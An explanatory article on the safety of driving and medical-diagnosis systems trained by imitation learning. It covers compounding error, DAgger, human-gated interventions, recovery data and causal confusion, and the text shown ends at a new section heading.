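# Safety of driving and diagnostic systems that learn from human experts and human mistakes

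## What it means for a driving or diagnostic system to learn from people

Imitation learning is a family of methods in which a computer program learns a skill from records of people using it, instead of from rules that a programmer writes. Developers of self-driving cars use it to turn recordings of human driving into software that steers, brakes and accelerates. Developers of medical software use closely related methods to turn clinicians' readings of scans and photographs into software that reads new ones. In both fields the program is usually a neural network, a large formula with adjustable numerical settings called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the network's outputs match the examples.

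Two simple systems make the vocabulary concrete. One network receives images from a camera behind the windscreen and puts out a steering angle. The other receives a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and puts out a decision on whether the patient should see an eye specialist. (Clinics photograph the retinas of people with diabetes because the disease can damage the small blood vessels there well before sight fails.)

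A demonstration is a record of what a person saw and what they then did or decided, such as a video frame with the angle of the steering wheel at that moment, or a retinal photograph with a clinician's verdict. The teacher is the person whose actions or judgements the system learns from. The answer attached to each case is its label. Driving labels take almost no extra work to collect, because the car logs the wheel's movements, but in medicine someone usually has to supply the labels or extract them from old records. A label that comes from what happened later, such as a biopsy result or a crash, is an outcome label.

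The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which treats the whole matter as ordinary supervised learning: given what the teacher saw, predict what the teacher did. With *n* demonstrations, training looks for the weights θ that achieve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(\pi_\theta(o_i),\,a_i\big)$$

where *o* is what the teacher saw, *a* is what the teacher did, π is the network, and ℓ is a penalty that grows with the gap between the network's answer and the teacher's. Nothing in the expression refers to where the car ended up or whether the patient kept her sight. The teacher's action counts as correct by definition.

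Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* that a developer whose system learns by imitating people doesn't have to specify a reward. In reinforcement learning, the main alternative, the program tries actions, usually in simulation, and receives points or penalties for the results. Someone therefore has to assign numbers to trade-offs, such as how smooth a ride must be to justify a minute's delay. With demonstrations, the developer can leave such trade-offs implicit in what people do.

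### When a reading becomes an action

A controller is a system whose output determines what happens next. That output may be a steering command or a decision to refer, recall or discharge a patient. The steering network is a controller. Whether the retinal network is one depends on how the clinic uses its output, a number such as 0.83 for how likely disease is. The network is a controller if the clinic books a specialist appointment for every patient above a cut-off and sends the rest a letter about next year's check, with nobody looking at the photographs again. It is only an adviser if an ophthalmologist reads every photograph before looking at the number.

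Choosing a cut-off means trading missed cases against false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears. Suppose 1,000 people come for screening and 100 of them have disease that needs a specialist. A network that flags 90 of those 100 has a sensitivity of 90%. If it clears 810 of the 900 healthy people, its specificity is also 90%. It refers 180 people, half of them healthy. A lower cut-off would catch some of the ten missed patients but send more healthy people to the specialist.

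Driving has no equally clear pair of numbers, and the comparison between the two fields starts to fail here because steering changes the next image. If the car drifts half a metre to the left, the next frame shows the road from that position, so an error alters the inputs to later decisions, and small errors can grow. Reading one patient's photograph does not change the next patient's photograph. A wrong discharge may seriously harm that patient, but it does not give the network unfamiliar inputs. Medicine does have a slower feedback loop, since a discharged patient generates no specialist's findings and later training data will lack them. That loop takes months or years, though, so people have a chance to step in.

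The two levels of driving automation that matter most here also differ in how much a person can step in. Level 2 is driver assistance that a person must supervise at all times. Level 4 is driving without a human driver within stated limits, such as a particular city. Carscoops reported in 2026 that customer-owned Teslas remain Level 2 even with the company's Full Self-Driving software. Waymo's robotaxis operate at Level 4, carrying passengers with nobody at the wheel. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo rejects the idea that a developer can reach Level 4 simply by improving a driver-assistance system. One company can offer both supervised and unsupervised driving. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) lists unsupervised robotaxi rides in Dallas and Houston from April, alongside customer software that still requires an attentive driver. The retinal network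 can roughly correspond to either level, depending on whether a specialist confirms each decision.

### What developers take from people, and from which people

Developers use human data in different ways. The steering network is trained to copy drivers' actions, and the retinal network is trained to copy graders' judgements. A grader may label a photograph years after the patient left the clinic, from the image alone and with nothing at stake. The grader avoids the hurry of a working day but lacks the patient's history, which the clinician on the spot would have had.

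The remaining way is to treat a recorded mistake as an example to avoid. Xu and colleagues describe labels as what lets a driving system distinguish behaviour it should learn from behaviour it should avoid. Plain behavioural cloning has no such labels, so it learns to reproduce mistakes in the recordings along with everything else. A developer who spots a mistake can discard the clip, which keeps the system from copying the mistake but teaches it nothing about mistakes. The developer can instead keep the clip and attach a penalty or a better action for the same situation. In diagnosis, an outcome can serve as the label, as when a biopsy shows cancer in a patient whose scan a radiologist had read as normal.

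What a system learns from people depends on who teaches it. Some developers use selected experts, such as trained test drivers or a panel of retinal specialists. Others use ordinary practitioners, such as car owners or the clinicians on shift when a scan arrives. Selected experts presumably make fewer errors, but there are few of them, and covering rare situations takes a great many records. Research papers blur the distinction because machine learning researchers customarily call any source of demonstrations an "expert". Xu and colleagues, for example, refer to expert demonstrations but warn that these are often noisy and may contain poor behaviour.

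A third arrangement is to record ordinary people and select the clips in which they drove well. Greenspun (2023) quotes a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk that describes this approach at Tesla. By early 2023, Tesla's experimental planner had analysed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars. Shroff, a member of the project, said the system would not be limited to the average customer's skill "because we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well." Human labellers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, graded the clips, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". The system therefore learned from the labellers' judgement as well as the drivers' actions, and could inherit the oversights of either group. For example, a labeller can see from a video of the road that a turn was smooth, but it is harder to tell whether the driver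 checked the mirror.

### Three ways for the copy to go wrong

A system that learns from people can fail by copying a good teacher inaccurately, by copying an action without learning the reason for it, or by faithfully copying a bad teacher. ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which drove a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University, had early forms of all three problems. Histories of the field usually treat it as the first driving network trained by imitation.

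Learning to drive from a person is usually dated to 1989, which is slightly too early. *ALVINN*, the paper in which Pomerleau introduced the network, describes training it on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads. The correct answer for each picture was calculated as the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. That network steered the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second, but training on a person's driving was still a hope for the future. By November 1990, *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) had reported a network that learned from a human driver in under five minutes. A companion paper gives the procedure. Someone drove the van at about 4 miles per hour while the network took each camera image as input and the driver's current steering direction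 as the label. Afterwards the network could drive stretches of road outside the training run at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so a recording of one contains no view from the verge and no example of steering back from it, and this gap gets worse as the driver gets better. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau filled it artificially. His software shifted every image seven steps to the left and seven to the right, a quarter of a metre at a time, and corrected the steering label for each shift, which turned one demonstration into fifteen. The general problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the system meets in use. The retinal network can suffer from it too, even if its graders are superb and its training photographs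 are sharp, when a clinic uses it with an old camera that takes dim photographs.

A network can learn to copy an action without learning the reason for it. Besides a steering direction, the 1989 network indicated whether the road was lighter or darker than the ground beside it, and it received the same fact about the previous image as an input. That fact rarely changes from one image to the next, so the network could have been right nearly every time by copying the input and ignoring the image. Pomerleau anticipated this and fed random values into that input during early training, so that only the image could supply the answer. The network was not imitating a person in this case, but the mechanism is the same when people supply the labels. If a hospital photographed its sickest patients with one model of camera and everyone else with another, a network could match the specialists' verdicts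 from the tint of the image while learning almost nothing about blood vessels.

Human drivers twitch, glance away and correct late, and Pomerleau noted that these momentary steering errors ended up in the training data. His system kept 200 road scenes and replaced 15 at a time. Ten of those replaced were the scenes the network already handled best, so that long straight stretches would not crowd out the bends. With this rule alone, the driver's slips would have accumulated because the network could not fit them, so he picked the other five at random. This works for slips because they are irregular and inconsistent with the surrounding frames. It would do little about a driver who cuts every left-hand bend. That is a systematic error, which teachers share and repeat in the same kind of case, so averaging over more teachers does not remove it. For example, if five graders trained in the same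 department all overlook the same faint swelling, they will agree on the wrong label.

Counting how often the system agrees with recordings of the teacher that were held back from training is an obvious check, but a weak one against any of these failures. The held-back recordings contain only situations that the teacher got into. The misleading cue still appears alongside the right answer in them, so a system that relies on the cue can score well. Where the teacher made mistakes, the system scores higher by repeating them.

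### What products learn from in 2026

Tesla gets its raw training data mostly from ordinary drivers. On its product page, *The Future of Transport*, the company says that Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is trained on anonymized data from billions of miles on real roads, and that its fleet has over six million vehicles. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, argues that human data teaches the system values as well as skill. Teslarati reports his examples, such as whether to go around a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane, and his claim that training on human data gives the system values "aligned with what humans value". That conclusion seems too quick, because recordings show what drivers do, and plenty of drivers do things at the wheel that they would not defend. Tesla also no longer relies on imitation alone, since its first-quarter update mentions an improved reinforcement-learning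 stage in version 14.3, released in April 2026.

Tesla's page leaves out how the company now chooses drivers or clips, and how many of the miles humans drove themselves rather than supervising the software. Isaacson's book is more specific, but it describes the practice in early 2023.

Waymo has moved further away from learning from human drivers. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that the company once relied heavily on "high-quality manual driving data" and that its driverless mileage now far exceeds it. The paper does not say who drove the manual miles or what made them high-quality. A program called the Critic now flags poor driving in the records of Waymo's own cars, so the system learns from its own mistakes rather than people's. The company generates better behaviour for the same events, trains on that, and tests the result in simulation before release.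 The "Teacher" models that Waymo describes are also software, large networks whose outputs train smaller ones that fit in the car. Waymo's research still uses human examples. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a set of Waymo slides from 2025, starts from copying experts at scale and then adjusts the model to human preferences, on the grounds that a model trained towards an incomplete objective can become a safety hazard.

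Wayve, a British company that supplies driving software to carmakers, started with data from its own staff. According to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*, employees collected less than 40 hours of driving around Cambridge, which was enough for a model to drive around the block and respond correctly to traffic lights. *Wayve’s latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving* (James, 2025) reports that by March 2025 the data came from Wayve's fleet and from partners, and a Microsoft article also lists simulated data. Wayve's 2026 funding announcement, which Zenzic reposted, reports data from over 70 countries and plans for a robotaxi service with Uber in London. The number of countries indicates how varied the data is, but it doesn't measure how well any of those people drove.

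In diagnosis, whether a system learns from selected experts or ordinary practitioners tends to depend on the type of product. Image readers, like the retinal network, typically learn from labels that clinicians assign to individual images, sometimes in a specially organized grading exercise. If a description of the training data calls these clinicians only "specialists", readers still don't know how many of them read each image or how the developer handled disagreements. Report-drafting models, which write a first version of a radiologist's report, typically learn from hospital archives that pair scans with the reports doctors wrote during routine work. Those doctors also had the patient's notes and earlier scans. When one of them wrote "unchanged since March", she had looked at the scan from March. A model trained to produce her report from the new scan alone can learn to write the same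 phrase without making the comparison.

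## How small copying errors grow when the system acts on its own

Because steering changes the next camera image, one small copying error can lead to a larger one. If the network turns the wheel slightly too little on a bend, the next image comes from a position that the demonstrations cover less well. Its next steering command is then likely to be a little worse, and a second or two later the car may be somewhere that no demonstration covers. The system's own actions have caused a distribution shift, and researchers call the resulting build-up of mistakes compounding error.

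Distribution shift can also come from outside the controller. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the shift caused by a controller's copying errors from the shift caused by disturbances and a faulty model of the vehicle. A controller that copied its teacher perfectly would have no compounding error, but a crosswind could still push the vehicle into an unfamiliar situation. The clinic with the old camera has only the outside problem, because each photograph is dim regardless of how the network read the previous one.

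### The quadratic bound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) works out how bad the build-up of errors can get. In its analysis, a drive lasts T steps, and each step gets a penalty from 0 (perfect) to 1 (as bad as a step can be). The error rate ε is the chance that the network's action differs from the teacher's, averaged over the situations the teacher met.

Until its first error, the network does what the teacher would have done. It therefore meets the situations that the teacher would have met, and ε describes it correctly. The chance of a first error at any one step is at most ε on average, so the chance of an error somewhere in the drive is at most Tε. After that first error ε guarantees nothing, because the network may now be in situations that played no part in measuring it. At worst every remaining step costs 1, and at most T steps remain. Write J(π)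 for the expected total cost when the network drives and J(π\*) for the cost when the teacher does. Multiplying the chance of an error by the most it can cost gives

$$J(\pi)\ \le\ J(\pi^*) + T\varepsilon\cdot T\ =\ J(\pi^*) + \varepsilon T^2 .$$

If an error left later situations unchanged, ε would hold at every step and the extra cost would be at most εT. Doubling the length of the drive would then double the extra cost, whereas under the quadratic bound it can quadruple. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the bound is tight, meaning that on some tasks the extra cost does grow with the square of T. This is the worst case, and on many tasks the extra cost grows more slowly.

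Some numbers help here. Take a controller that makes ten decisions a second for one minute, so T = 600, and let ε = 0.001. If each error spoils only its own step, the expected number of bad steps is 600 × 0.001 = 0.6. Now suppose instead that the car never recovers from its first error. Step *t* is then bad whenever an error has happened at or before it, which has probability 1 − 0.999^*t*, and the expected number of bad steps is

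$$\sum_{t=1}^{600}\left(1-0.999^{\,t}\right)\ \approx\ 149 .$$

The bound itself gives 360, because it counts the full 600 steps for an error even if the error comes near the end. The average of 149 averages over the roughly 55% of minutes that contain no error and the other 45%, in which the car spends about 33 seconds off course on average. If the drive lasts two minutes, the figure for isolated errors rises from 0.6 to 1.2, and the figure without recovery rises from 149 to about 502.

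Most real driving falls between these cases. If the car needs one second, or ten steps, to get back on course after each error, about six steps in the minute are bad. If the car cannot recover, halving the error rate only reduces the number of bad steps from 149 to 82. At least in this example, a developer gains far more from teaching the network to recover than from making it copy the expert more closely.

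### DAgger: labels for the situations the learner reaches

More recordings of good driving don't teach recovery, because a good driver seldom has anything to recover from. Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects labels in the situations that the network itself gets into:

1. The teacher drives, and the developer trains a first network on the recording. This is ordinary behavioural cloning.
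2. The network drives, and a computer records the situations it reaches.
3. For each of those situations, the teacher supplies the action that they would have taken.
4. The developer adds these new examples to all the old ones and trains a new network on the whole collection.
5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4 for a number of rounds, then keeps the network that does best on validation data.

In early rounds, the teacher can also make a random share of the driving decisions. Otherwise, a poor first network would fill the collected data with situations that a better network would never encounter.

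With enough rounds, at least one network in the series satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon_N + O(1),$$

where O(1) stands for an amount that does not grow with T. The error rate ε_N now refers to situations that the learners reached, and it is the rate of the best single network in hindsight. The quantity *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher drives from then on. In the example with one-second recovery, *u* is about 10. When a teacher can put things right within a few steps, *u* stays small and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. When one wrong action can do damage that even the teacher could not repair, *u* can be as large as T, and the quadratic bound returns. DAgger therefore can't promise much about a car that is already sliding towards a ditch.

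Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing video game, Super Tux Kart, with a person as the teacher. The track floats in space, so a kart that strays too far falls off. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. The cloned controller did not improve with more laps of human driving, since the laps were nearly all alike. The DAgger controller no longer fell off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., where the teacher was a planning program, the cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles. The teacher always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its examples never showed what to do right next to one. These are simple games with simple controllers, but the failures match the theory's predictions.

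DAgger assumes that the teacher can give a good label for any situation the learner reaches. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The learner was SimLingo, a camera-based driving network. The teacher was PDM-Lite, a program that reads the positions of other road users directly from the simulator and gets near-perfect scores when it drives by itself. The researchers took moments shortly before collisions and simulated what would happen if the car followed the teacher's plan. Roughly 30% of the plans still led towards a collision.

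One problem was that PDM-Lite responds to most predicted collisions by braking along its planned route, which doesn't help once the car is too close to stop. It could also react to a vehicle that SimLingo's cameras could not see, which gave SimLingo nothing visible to learn from. Zhong and colleagues gave PDM-Lite the option of swerving, timed its takeovers for just before a crash became unavoidable, and limited its view to SimLingo's. After further training, SimLingo's success rate on Fail2Drive, a test of unfamiliar situations, rose from 55% to 66%. On the long routes of the Longest6 v2 benchmark, its driving score, which combines distance completed with penalties for infractions, doubled from 22 to 44.

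*CLEAR* (2026) reports that earlier methods, even with large-scale imitation learning, failed every route on Longest6 v2, a benchmark of long routes. These failures don't show that errors compounded and grew quadratically, because long routes are hard to complete even when errors are independent. A car with a 90% chance of driving each kilometre safely, regardless of what happened earlier, has only a 12% chance of completing 20 kilometres. To detect compounding, researchers have to look at what happens after an error.

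A software teacher needs little besides computing time to produce labels, so DAgger can run at a scale no human teacher could match. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that DAgger with self-play, in which the controller learns among other cars that are also learning, beat both plain cloning and single-car DAgger beyond 10 million steps.

### HG-DAgger: a person who takes over

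Another difficulty with DAgger is that a person who labels the network's driving as it happens turns a steering wheel that controls the car only some of the time, or never. People steer by feeling and seeing how the car responds. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that without this feedback the wheel seems to lag, the person starts to overcorrect, and the labels get worse. On a real road, DAgger also puts a half-trained network in control of a car.

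In HG-DAgger (HG stands for human-gated), the network drives while a person watches. When the person judges that the car has entered an unsafe situation, they take over (an intervention), steer back to a safe position and return control. HG-DAgger adds only the person's driving during these recoveries to the training data, so every label comes from someone fully in control. An intervention also indicates that something was wrong just before it, but HG-DAgger does not use this as a training label.

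Kelly and colleagues compared the methods on a real car, with a simulated road and simulated stationary cars. A safety driver monitored the vehicle while a second person, who could see the simulated scene, operated an extra wheel and pedals. All the controllers started from the same network, cloned from 10,000 labels, and were then trained for five more rounds, with up to 2,000 labels in each. In the test, the cloned controller hit one simulated car and left the road six times. The DAgger controller hit one car and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger controller did neither.

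Judging from the published rates per metre, the cloned and DAgger controllers each drove only about a kilometre in this test, so the difference between one collision and none could easily be luck. The difference between six road departures and one or none is better evidence that learning from recoveries helps, though it comes from just five obstacle layouts. In simulation, DAgger's performance became unstable in later rounds, as the network gained more control. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent lag had spoiled the person's labels.

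The researchers also used the interventions to derive a warning signal. Their controller consisted of several networks, and they measured how much the networks' outputs differed when the person took over. They used the average over the later interventions as a threshold for "doubt". In simulation, the car had about 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started in situations above the threshold as when it started below it.

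### Recovery data without a teacher on call

Interactive teaching takes time and a suitable car or simulator, which Gahlawat and colleagues consider prohibitively expensive for many safety-critical systems. The older and cheaper approach is to manufacture examples of getting back on course from positions the teacher never visited. Pomerleau's shifted images for ALVINN were this kind of recovery data.

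NVIDIA trained its 2016 driving network partly on off-centre views from real cameras, one mounted on each side of the car's central camera. The developers changed the steering labels on the side images to bring the car back to the centre. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, notes that NVIDIA also used synthetically shifted and rotated views. Waymo extended the idea from single images to whole trajectories in ChauffeurNet, a 2018 research network. Its developers displaced the car from its recorded path and trained the network to follow a smooth path back.

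In all of these, the developer invents both the mistake and the correction. The correction assumes that returning to the human's path is right, which usually holds for a small drift within a lane but can be wrong when another vehicle has moved into that path. The developer also has to guess which mistakes the network will make. If it tends to enter junctions at a slightly wrong angle, thousands of examples of sideways drift on straight roads may not help it much.

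### Newer theory: when plain cloning is enough

The quadratic bound shows how much harm a given error rate can do. More recent theory looks at how the developer trained the network, and some of its results are more encouraging than the bound while others are less so.

When a system chooses from a fixed set of options, such as moves in chess or words in a sentence, longer tasks may not make plain cloning perform worse, provided that training minimizes the log loss. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) credits this result to Foster and colleagues (2024). The log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the teacher's actual choice. Added up along a demonstration, it measures the probability that the network gives to the teacher's whole sequence of choices. A network that does well on this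 measure rarely departs from the teacher anywhere in the sequence, which is a stronger property than being right at a typical step. The older bound still applies when a developer knows only the error rate per step.

Because steering angles vary continuously, a right-or-wrong count would record an error at almost every step, even when the driver steers 3.00 degrees and the network outputs 3.01. The error rate ε would then be close to 1, which makes the quadratic bound useless. The natural alternative is to measure the difference between the two angles, but the results for that measure are also unfavorable.

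Simchowitz and colleagues consider stable systems, in which the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially fast. They prove that even for these systems, there are tasks on which every smooth, deterministic copy of a smooth, deterministic teacher makes exponentially larger errors when it acts on its own than it does on the teacher's data. The exponent grows with the number of steps. The result covers any method that learns from recordings alone, including reinforcement learning from recorded data.

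The proof uses two systems that respond differently to the controls. The demonstrations don't show which one the learner is controlling, and the corrections that steady one will destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the teacher. In a simulation of one such task, a controller that did nothing strayed further than the learned controllers at first but ended up closer to the target than any of them.

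It is hard to say how much this matters for cars. The theorem shows that hard tasks exist, but not that road driving is one of them. It also assumes that the learner does not know how the system responds to its controls, whereas carmakers know a great deal about how their vehicles respond to steering. In the simulation, errors grew more slowly when the network sampled its actions from a distribution, as diffusion policies do, and more slowly still when it committed to several actions at a time. Plain cloning can also work if the teacher's data is sufficiently spread around the usual path. This gives some theoretical support for recovery data, which developers had been using since ALVINN because it worked.

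### Closed-loop experiments in 2026

Kieto's study gives a very favourable account of plain cloning. Kieto tested a cloned controller in closed loop in the CARLA simulator, so the controller's own actions determined the situations it met next. It was trained on 448 short recordings of the simulator's autopilot, about 3.3 hours in total, with no DAgger data or purpose-made recovery data. The network controlled throttle, brake and steering 20 times a second. According to Kieto, it drove for hours without a collision, on routes from the training data and on new ones, and sometimes returned to the road after leaving it.

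At 20 decisions a second, a controller makes 72,000 decisions in an hour. If it made one error in a thousand and never recovered, it would stay on course for about 50 seconds on average. If Kieto's account is right, the network must have been correcting most of its own errors. Every recording started with the car up to 25 centimetres off centre and up to 3 degrees off its heading, and Kieto suggests the network may have learned how to recover from seeing the autopilot make small corrections.

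The evidence for this is thin, as Kieto acknowledges. The hours of driving come from the author's own observations, with no logged routes or collision counts. There was no other traffic. The network also received a series of points along the lane ahead, which the simulator calculated from its map and the car's exact position. These points always show accurately where the lane is, even after the car has left it, which must make recovery much easier than from camera images alone.

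*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six released driving models on 269 turns from three simulators that reconstruct real recorded drives. The models completed 36% of the turns on average, although four of them had succeeded on 86–95% of turns when tested on recorded cases. The recorded human drives passed 88–100% of the turns.

In one of the simulators, each turn began from eight slightly different starts. The cars corrected most of these differences before reaching the junction, and the failures developed inside it. Rotating the cars by 4 degrees at the entrance to turns they normally completed caused three controllers, each rotated in its more vulnerable direction, to fail on 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs. In the DAgger bound, *u* therefore depends on where the car is, because an error that has almost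 no effect on a straight road can ruin a turn.

Gao and colleagues then retrained the lane-keeping network of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, adjusting only 5% of its weights. In one simulator, the network completed 19% of turns before retraining, 51% after training on recorded drives and 76% after DAgger. Leaving out the examples from the network's own driving lowered the result by 9 to 15 percentage points, depending on the simulator, so those examples account for part of the improvement.

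Recovery data was more disappointing. The researchers pushed the car off its line during turns, labelled the way back and trained the network further. It then recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a version trained equally long without new data. But it did no better on undisturbed turns in any of the three simulators. The network had learned to correct the errors the researchers introduced, which were evidently different from the ones it made itself.

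### Single readings, reports and successive questions

When the retinal network reads one photograph and stops, T = 1, so εT² and εT are equal. Because one reading does not change the next photograph, errors do not compound from patient to patient, and an error rate of 0.001 gives an expected 0.6 misreadings over 600 patients.

A model that drafts a radiology report is a less obvious case. It typically writes one word at a time and takes its own earlier words as input, so if it begins by describing the wrong lung, later sentences may follow the mistake. Ross and colleagues' third experiment was similar. A program read handwritten words letter by letter, using its previous answer as a clue to the next letter. It got 83.6% of letters right when trained with correct previous letters, and 85.5% after DAgger. Only a small part of the input depends on earlier answers, since the image of the next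 letter doesn't change. Ross and colleagues give this as the reason why a rival training method, which had been unstable in Super Mario Bros., did well here. A scan also stays the same while the model writes about it, and the model chooses each word from a fixed set, so in theory copying errors should grow less in report-drafting than in steering.

Compounding is a more serious concern when a diagnostic system chooses the next question or test. For example, a system might learn from transcripts of clinicians interviewing patients with chest pain. It asks about meals where a clinician would have asked about exertion, gets answers that suggest indigestion, and asks more about digestion. Few of the transcripts include three questions about food and none about climbing stairs, so the system's own question has led it into a situation it has seen few examples of. With 15 questions and an error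 rate of 2%, isolated errors would produce an average of 0.3 bad questions per interview. If every question after the first error were also bad, the average would be about 2.2. Errors grow much less than in the driving example because the interview is short, but a single missing question can be enough to send home a patient who needs treatment.

DAgger should in one respect be easier to apply to diagnostic interviews than to driving. A clinician can read the system's interviews at leisure and write down the question they would have asked at each point, whereas a driver has to make corrections with a steering wheel that seems to lag. But the transcript doesn't show how the patient would have answered the clinician's question, so the next round needs new or simulated patients. With real patients, a clinician would presumably have to watch and take over when necessary, as in HG-DAgger.

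The system can often recover easily from a mistake in an interview, since it can still ask the question it missed. Some tests and treatments are harder to undo. If the system recommends antibiotics before anyone has taken blood for a culture, the culture may come back negative despite an infection, and an expert who takes over then can't recover the lost result.

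## When the system copies the action but misses the reason

When a pedestrian steps off the kerb, the driver brakes and a light on the dashboard comes on. A network that learns from video of both the road and the dashboard can predict the braking from the pedestrian or from the light. If it uses the light, the error is called causal confusion, which means predicting an expert's action from something that accompanies it rather than from its cause. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) use this example to illustrate the problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, but they did not try it on a real car.

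Causal confusion differs from label noise because every label here is correct. The driver was right to brake. It also differs from distribution shift because the fault lies in what the network has learned, though that fault may do no harm until a shift breaks the link between the sign and the action. In the recordings, the light and the braking go together. Once the network drives, the light comes on only after the network brakes, so a network that has learned to brake only when the light is on never starts braking.

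Suppose the camera takes ten frames a second and the driver brakes once in a minute, for three seconds. The light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking a moment earlier. A network that copies the light is wrong only on the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, so it agrees with the driver on 598 of 600 frames, or 99.7%. A network that looks for pedestrians would be unlikely to match that score. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard as a hidden confounder, an unrecorded common cause of the braking and the light. This common cause lets the light predict the driver's action so well without influencing it.

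### Why more input can make driving worse

Covering the dashboard would fix this network, because it would then have to rely on the road. De Haan and colleagues regard this pattern, in which a controller performs worse when given more information, as the telltale symptom of causal confusion. They tested for it in five simulated tasks, including three Atari games, by adding the teacher's previous action to the input. In the games, the action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. In Pong, the network given this number predicted held-back demonstrations better than the network without it, but scored fewer points when it played. Across the tasks, networks with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to catch up or never did.

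A car's recent path reveals the driver's previous action in much the same way. De Haan and colleagues reprint results from Wang and colleagues, who trained two networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The network that received the car's past positions had the lower prediction error on recorded driving, 0.83 against 0.99. When it drove, it covered just over half the distance of the other network, with more than twice as many interventions and nearly twice as many collisions. The intervention and collision counts varied widely around their averages, but the network that received past positions did worse on all the driving measures.

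The likely reason is that people seldom change what they are doing from one tenth of a second to the next. Repeating the driver's last action therefore predicts the next one very well, but it is useless as a way to drive. ALVINN's 1989 network could have learned the same shortcut with its road-brightness input.

### Finding the true cause by experiment

Recordings alone generally can't show which inputs influenced the teacher, so de Haan and colleagues propose experiments with "targeted interventions", which here means deliberately changing an input rather than having a supervisor take over. If the input consists of *n* separate quantities, each of which either influences the teacher or doesn't, there are 2^*n* possible explanations of the teacher's behaviour, or over a billion for 30 quantities.

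The researchers train a single network to act under all of them:

$$\pi_G(X) = f\big([X \odot G,\ G]\big)$$

Here *X* is the input and *G* is a list of ones and zeros, one for each quantity. Multiplying *X* by *G* hides every quantity marked with a zero. During training *G* is random, so the network is trained to act with each quantity sometimes visible and sometimes hidden.

Next, the network performs the task under various choices of *G*, and the researchers record the total reward for each run. A linear regression of reward on *G* gives each quantity a weight, which is high if runs tend to go better when the network can see that quantity. The brake light should get a low weight, because cars fail to brake when the network can see it. The regression estimates about *n* weights instead of scoring 2^*n* explanations one by one, so tens of runs were enough to find the true causes in the two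 simplest tasks.

If the teacher is available, the researchers can instead pick situations where different choices of *G* lead to different actions, and ask the teacher what to do. DAgger can also correct causal confusion, because its teacher labels situations where a pedestrian is ahead and the light is still off. But to reach similar results, it needed hundreds of labels on one simple task and tens of thousands on the other. Asking the teacher did not work in the Atari games, where only the reward-based version helped.

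De Haan and colleagues tested their method only in synthetic settings. It needs inputs already separated into meaningful quantities, which camera images are not, and it did worse when they scrambled the quantities together. Testing explanations by reward also means letting controllers with wrong explanations drive, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in traffic.

Later methods try to avoid these requirements. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) identify misleading inputs by varying the system's starting state, without using a reward or asking the teacher further questions. They tested this on two simple control tasks. *GABRIL* (2025) still describes causal confusion as a common problem. It uses recordings of where people looked to steer the network towards the relevant parts of the image.

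### Hiding past motion from ChauffeurNet

Waymo's ChauffeurNet received the car's own path over the previous eight seconds as one of its inputs. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) explain how this input could cause a failure at a stop sign. In most recorded frames of a car stopping, the car is already slowing down, so a network could learn to stop only when its past path shows the car slowing. Such a network would never start braking when driving by itself.

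Their remedy, past-motion dropout, deleted the car's past path from a random half of the training examples and left only its current position. In those examples, the network had to predict the driver's next move from the road, the signs and the other vehicles. (The displaced paths described earlier were a separate measure, against drift.) But the past path also shows how fast the car is moving, and without it the network's prediction of the next position spread out along the road. This is presumably why they deleted the path from only half the examples.

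Bansal and colleagues compared five versions of ChauffeurNet, but all five included the dropout, so its contribution is unknown. De Haan and colleagues tested a similar remedy, hiding inputs at random during training and showing all of them afterwards. It helped in the two simplest tasks, but less than targeted interventions did. It helped in only one of the three Atari games.

It is unclear whether the much larger networks in 2026 driving products still have this problem. Larger networks and more data of the same kind don't guarantee a fix, because the new recordings contain the same misleading link. Finding out would require closed-loop tests with individual inputs removed, which outsiders generally can't run on a proprietary system.

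### Chest drains and hospitals

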